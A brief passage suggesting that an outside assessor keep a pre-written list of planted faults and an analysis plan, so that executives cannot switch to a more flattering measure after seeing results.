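An outside assessor could keep the list of planted faults and the plan for analysing the results, both written before the first quarter. This would make it hard for executives to switch to a more flattering measure after seeing the results.
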